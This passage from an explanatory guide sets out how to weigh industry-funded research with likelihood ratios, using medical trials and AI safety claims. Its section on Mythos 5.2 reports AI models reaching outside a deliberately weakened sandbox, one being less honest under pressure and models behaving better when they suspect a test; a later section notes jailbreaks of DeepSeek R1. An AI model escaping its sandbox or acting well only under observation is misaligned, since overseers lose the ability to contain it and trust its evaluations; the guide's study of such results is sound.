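Sterne is right about where the error usually comes from, and Bero is right that readers often can't see it. Readers should therefore consider who funded a study, but only to account for errors that the other checks can't rule out. If a developer registers its test in advance and publishes every result, readers learn much less from knowing that it paid for the test. A reader who already trusts a result less because the developer could have hidden bad results also shouldn't discount it again because the developer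 is a company.

### Doctors who marked down good trials

Readers can also distrust funded research too much. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment on this in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They invented three drugs and wrote nine trial summaries for each, combining three levels of rigour with three statements about funding, which named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody. In the most rigorous version for one drug, patients took it or a rival for 36 months without knowing which, and the researchers counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In the least rigorous version, patients knew what they were taking, and the trial lasted four months and measured only cholesterol.

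The researchers invited 503 American doctors, and 269 took part. Each read three summaries and rated them on a scale from 1 to 7. Rigour affected the ratings most. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* reports that the odds of a higher score for rigour were nearly 8 times as great for the strongest trials as for the weakest, and the odds of being more willing to prescribe the drug were nearly 5 times as great.

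The funder mattered too. Science-Based Medicine, a blog by doctors, quotes the comparison between trials with a company funder and identical trials that named no funder:

| What the doctors rated | Odds of a higher rating with a company funder, compared with no funder named | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the trial | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| Confidence in the results | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
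| Willingness to prescribe the drug | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.94 |

If half the doctors would have prescribed a drug when the summary named no funder, odds of 0.68 mean that about 40% would have when it named a company. The gap between company and NIH funding was larger, roughly a factor of two. Some of that gap may reflect respect for the NIH, which funds only a small share of proposals. The company version also said that the lead author was a consultant to the company, so the doctors were reacting to two ties at once.

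Kesselheim explained in Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) that doctors marked down strong and weak trials by similar amounts, which he thought could keep good treatments from patients. Suppose a drug saves one life for every 100 people who take it, and 10,000 people need it. If distrust of the funder cuts the share who get it from 50% to 40%, ten more people die.

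Some doctors defended the sceptics. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) noted that a large, blinded trial can still have a weak comparison drug or a main measure that the company swapped after seeing the results. No summary can show all these decisions. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* added that it is rational to mark down company trials if such problems are more common in them, though nobody knows exactly how far to mark them down.

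Some discounting was therefore reasonable, but the strong trials should have been discounted less. Blinding stops doctors from favouring the sponsor's drug when they assess patients, and a large three-year trial is harder to hide than a small four-month one. Similarly, a company choosing an AI model would be wrong to treat a developer's fully documented test like an unsupported advertising claim.

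Readers don't always react this way. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a later experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, another experiment, found that naming an industry funder made no detectable difference to Dutch psychiatrists. Some readers may overreact to a funder while others ignore it, so a method for choosing the size of the markdown helps.

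### Weighing a result with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use one, a reader expresses their starting belief as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe for some task, so the odds are 1. An independent group tests the model, and will report a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.1 if it isn't. A favourable report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. Multiplying the original odds by 8 gives new odds of 8, which raises the reader's probability that the model is safe from 50% to 8 ÷ 9, or about 89%.

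Now suppose the developer runs the test. It can adjust the test until the model passes, and it can withhold a bad result. The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for what the reader will see.

| What the reader sees | Probability if the model is safe | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent group reports a favourable result | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
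| Developer reports a favourable result | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Developer reports an unfavourable result | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Developer runs the test but publishes nothing | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 9% |

The developer's good news is weak evidence because the reader would often have seen it anyway, but it should still raise the reader's belief from 50% to 66%.

An unfavourable report from the developer is stronger evidence than one from the independent group. If the independent group publishes everything, its unfavourable report has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, and lowers belief to 18%. The developer's unfavourable report lowers it to 9%, because a developer with a safe model would almost never publish one.

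The most important number is the 0.50, the chance of seeing good news even if the model isn't safe. Nobody can measure it for a particular company, but the earlier checks help estimate it. It should be higher if the developer could try many versions of the test and lower if outsiders could catch the developer hiding something. A reader who can't choose a single number can try several. At 0.30 belief rises to 76%, and at 0.70 only to 58%, so "around two-thirds" is a fair summary.

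The probabilities in this table are again only illustrations. Preregistration and open data would change them by making a misleading favourable report less likely.

| Who runs the test, and how | Favourable report if the model is safe | Favourable report if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with no safeguards | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Developer, with preregistration | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 78% |
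| Developer, with preregistration and open data | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 85% |
| Independent group | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |

On these numbers, a developer that tests its own product could recover most of the credibility it loses by doing so. Neither practice would help much if the test measured the wrong thing, but independent testing wouldn't either.

The starting belief matters as well. A developer's favourable report raises 80% confidence to 88%, but 10% confidence to only 17%. Ratios from separate studies can be multiplied only if the studies don't share a weakness. Starting from even odds, two independent studies with a ratio of 8 each give odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, while two reports of the same test still give odds of 8 to 1.

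### When silence is bad news

In the example, silence lowers belief as much as an unfavourable report does. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom gave a well-known argument for reading silence this way. Suppose five companies sell chatbots whose safety scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each company knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie. Customers will pay $1 for each point they expect a chatbot to score.

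If all five stay silent, customers expect the average and pay $60. The companies with 80 and 100 can get more by publishing their scores. Customers now know that a silent company has 20, 40 or 60, so they offer $40, and the company with 60 publishes. The offer to the remaining two falls to $30, so the company with 40 publishes. Only the worst company is left, and customers can infer from its silence that its score is 20.

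The argument depends on customers knowing that a silent company has a score to hide. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the developer in the earlier example ran the test, whether or not its model is safe. A reader then sees no result with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.904 if the model is safe, and 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.94 if it isn't. The ratio is 0.96, so belief that the model is safe falls only from 50% to 49%. Silence about a test the developer certainly ran would be strong evidence against the model, but here it is almost no evidence because the test probably never took place.

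The argument is also weaker when a company has another reason to stay silent. If there is a 30% chance that confidentiality would block publication whatever the result, silence about a known test lowers belief to 36% instead of 9%.

Customers also have to notice when a developer leaves out a result, and care about it. Developers have reported less and less about their models' environmental impact, which they probably wouldn't have done if buyers had punished them for it. Readers can also overlook a missing result in a long system card that reports 50 good ones. An omission is most informative when a developer stops reporting a test it used to report, because readers then know that the test exists and that the developer can run it.

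### A reassuring claim about Mythos 5.2

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. In November 2026 Anthropic reported tests in which it deliberately weakened a sandbox to see whether its models would exploit the weakness. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security. The figure was 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

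Anthropic ran the tests and sells the model, so it stood to gain from a low rate. It published the result when it launched Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The 39% did Anthropic little harm by then, even though it looks like a finding against the company's interest. The public already knew that Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of a British government test, and a high figure for the old model makes the new one look better.

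Anthropic has a fairly good record of publishing bad news. In its report on Mythos 5.1, the version in between, it disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond the sandbox. It also said that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. So Anthropic would probably have published a disappointing figure for Mythos 5.2 more readily than the developer in the example.

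The test supports a narrower claim than the news coverage suggested. Kovacs (2026) doesn't specify in the headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, which model Mythos 5.2 is being compared with. Mythos 5.2 broke the rules in 3.1% of scenarios, far less often than Mythos 5 (39%) but about as often as Opus 5.5 (3.3%). Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 scenarios per model to show that 3.1% is lower than 3.3%. For the gap between 3.1% and 39%, even 32 scenarios per model would be enough. Mythos 5.2 would break the rules in about 1 and Mythos 5 in about 12, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two models were equally likely to break them.

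The percentages also don't show how often Mythos 5.2 would do this in customers' work. A customer's sandbox should be harder to escape, which would lower the rate, but the customer's tasks may give the model more reasons to try.

The most serious doubt is whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how such suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The post cites a different set of Anthropic's tests, in which researchers examined the model's internal workings. They found signs in 43% of the transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

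We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that Mythos 5.2 never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, so all of its violations came from the other scenarios. If it suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, its violation rate in the rest was 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or 5.4%, which is still far below 39%. But if it suspected one in 90%, its rate in the rest was 31%, and most of the improvement might not be real. To compare the two models properly, we would also need to know how often Mythos 5 suspected a test.

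Outside opinion helps only a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but he was commenting on Anthropic's own system card. The UK AI Security Institute's finding about the model's suspicion of tests doesn't confirm the 3.1% either. The best confirmation would come from the institute or a rival developer running its own sandbox test in a setting the model takes to be real.

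It helps to weigh two claims separately. The first is that Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test. For this to be false, Anthropic would have had to misreport or badly miscount its results while METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal systems. If the chance of seeing this report is 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.05 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 19, and a 50% belief in the claim rises to 95%.

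The other claim is that Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside its limits in real work. The developer in the example had a 0.50 chance of reporting good news even if its claim was false. Anthropic's record of disclosure might lower that to 0.35, but the chance that the model recognised the test might raise it to 0.45. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.45, or 2.1, and belief rises to 68%. Other readers may choose different numbers, but to justify a much higher ratio they would have to explain why a good result in this test is such strong evidence about real work.

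A careful reader could defend this wording: "In Anthropic's own tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, far less often than Mythos 5 (39%) and about as often as Opus 5.5 (3.3%). The model often suspects that it is being tested, so its behaviour in real use could be worse."

### The vendor test of DeepSeek

Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 is easier to weigh. Cisco gained from an alarming result, and its counts support only the claim that R1 was easy to jailbreak.

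Suppose the probability of Cisco's report was 0.95 if the claim was true and 0.40 if it was false, a ratio of about 2.4. The US government's later test also supported the claim, but the government had its own reason to want a Chinese model to look bad, so we might give its result a ratio of 4 instead of 8. Starting from a belief of 50%, or even odds, multiplying by both ratios gives odds of about 9.5 to 1, which is a belief of about 90%.

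The defensible wording is "In January 2025 Cisco, which sells AI security products, found a way to make DeepSeek R1 comply with each of 50 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 405B complied with 48 and GPT-4o with 43, so R1 was one of several leading models that were easy to jailbreak."

### The full checklist

A reader can start by writing the claim in one sentence and noting how likely it seemed before the report came out, then work through these questions in order.

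| Question | Believe the claim more if | Believe it less if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who did the work, who paid, and what do they sell? | Nobody involved gains from the result | The result helps to sell something, or the ties are unknown |
| 2. Which result would have paid? | The publisher was free to stay silent about a result that harms it | The result is the one that pays |
| 3. What did they test but not publish, and who could block publication? | They registered a plan and give full counts | They dropped a test without explanation, or the developer had a veto |
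| 4. What did they count, out of how many, and compared with what? | The results table supports the headline | The headline goes further than the table |
| 5. Which version and settings did they test, and who did the scoring? | They match the product on sale, and people checked the scores | The model was experimental, or only a related model scored it |
| 6. Could the model tell that it was in a test? | It behaves the same when it believes the situation is real | It behaves well mainly when it suspects a test |
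| 7. Who has confirmed the result? | Someone with the opposite interest ran a new test | Only partners have, or reports that cite the same test |
| 8. Does it answer the question you have? | The test resembles the use you care about | Nobody has studied that use |

Then turn the answers into a weight:

1. Estimate how probable this report would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false.
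2. Divide the first number by the second, and multiply your starting odds by the result.
3. Repeat with a more generous and a harsher estimate. If the answer changes a lot, use a range.
4. Write the claim again in words you could defend, including who ran the test, the count, the comparison and the biggest remaining doubt.

### The five-minute version

1. Find out who published the result and what they sell (one minute).
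2. Ask whether they would have published the opposite result (30 seconds).
3. Find the results table, and note the count, the total and the comparison (two minutes).
4. Search for a test by someone who would have preferred a different answer (one minute).
5. If the publisher gains from the result and nobody else has confirmed it, treat it as a reason to lean towards the claim, and name the publisher whenever you repeat it (30 seconds).
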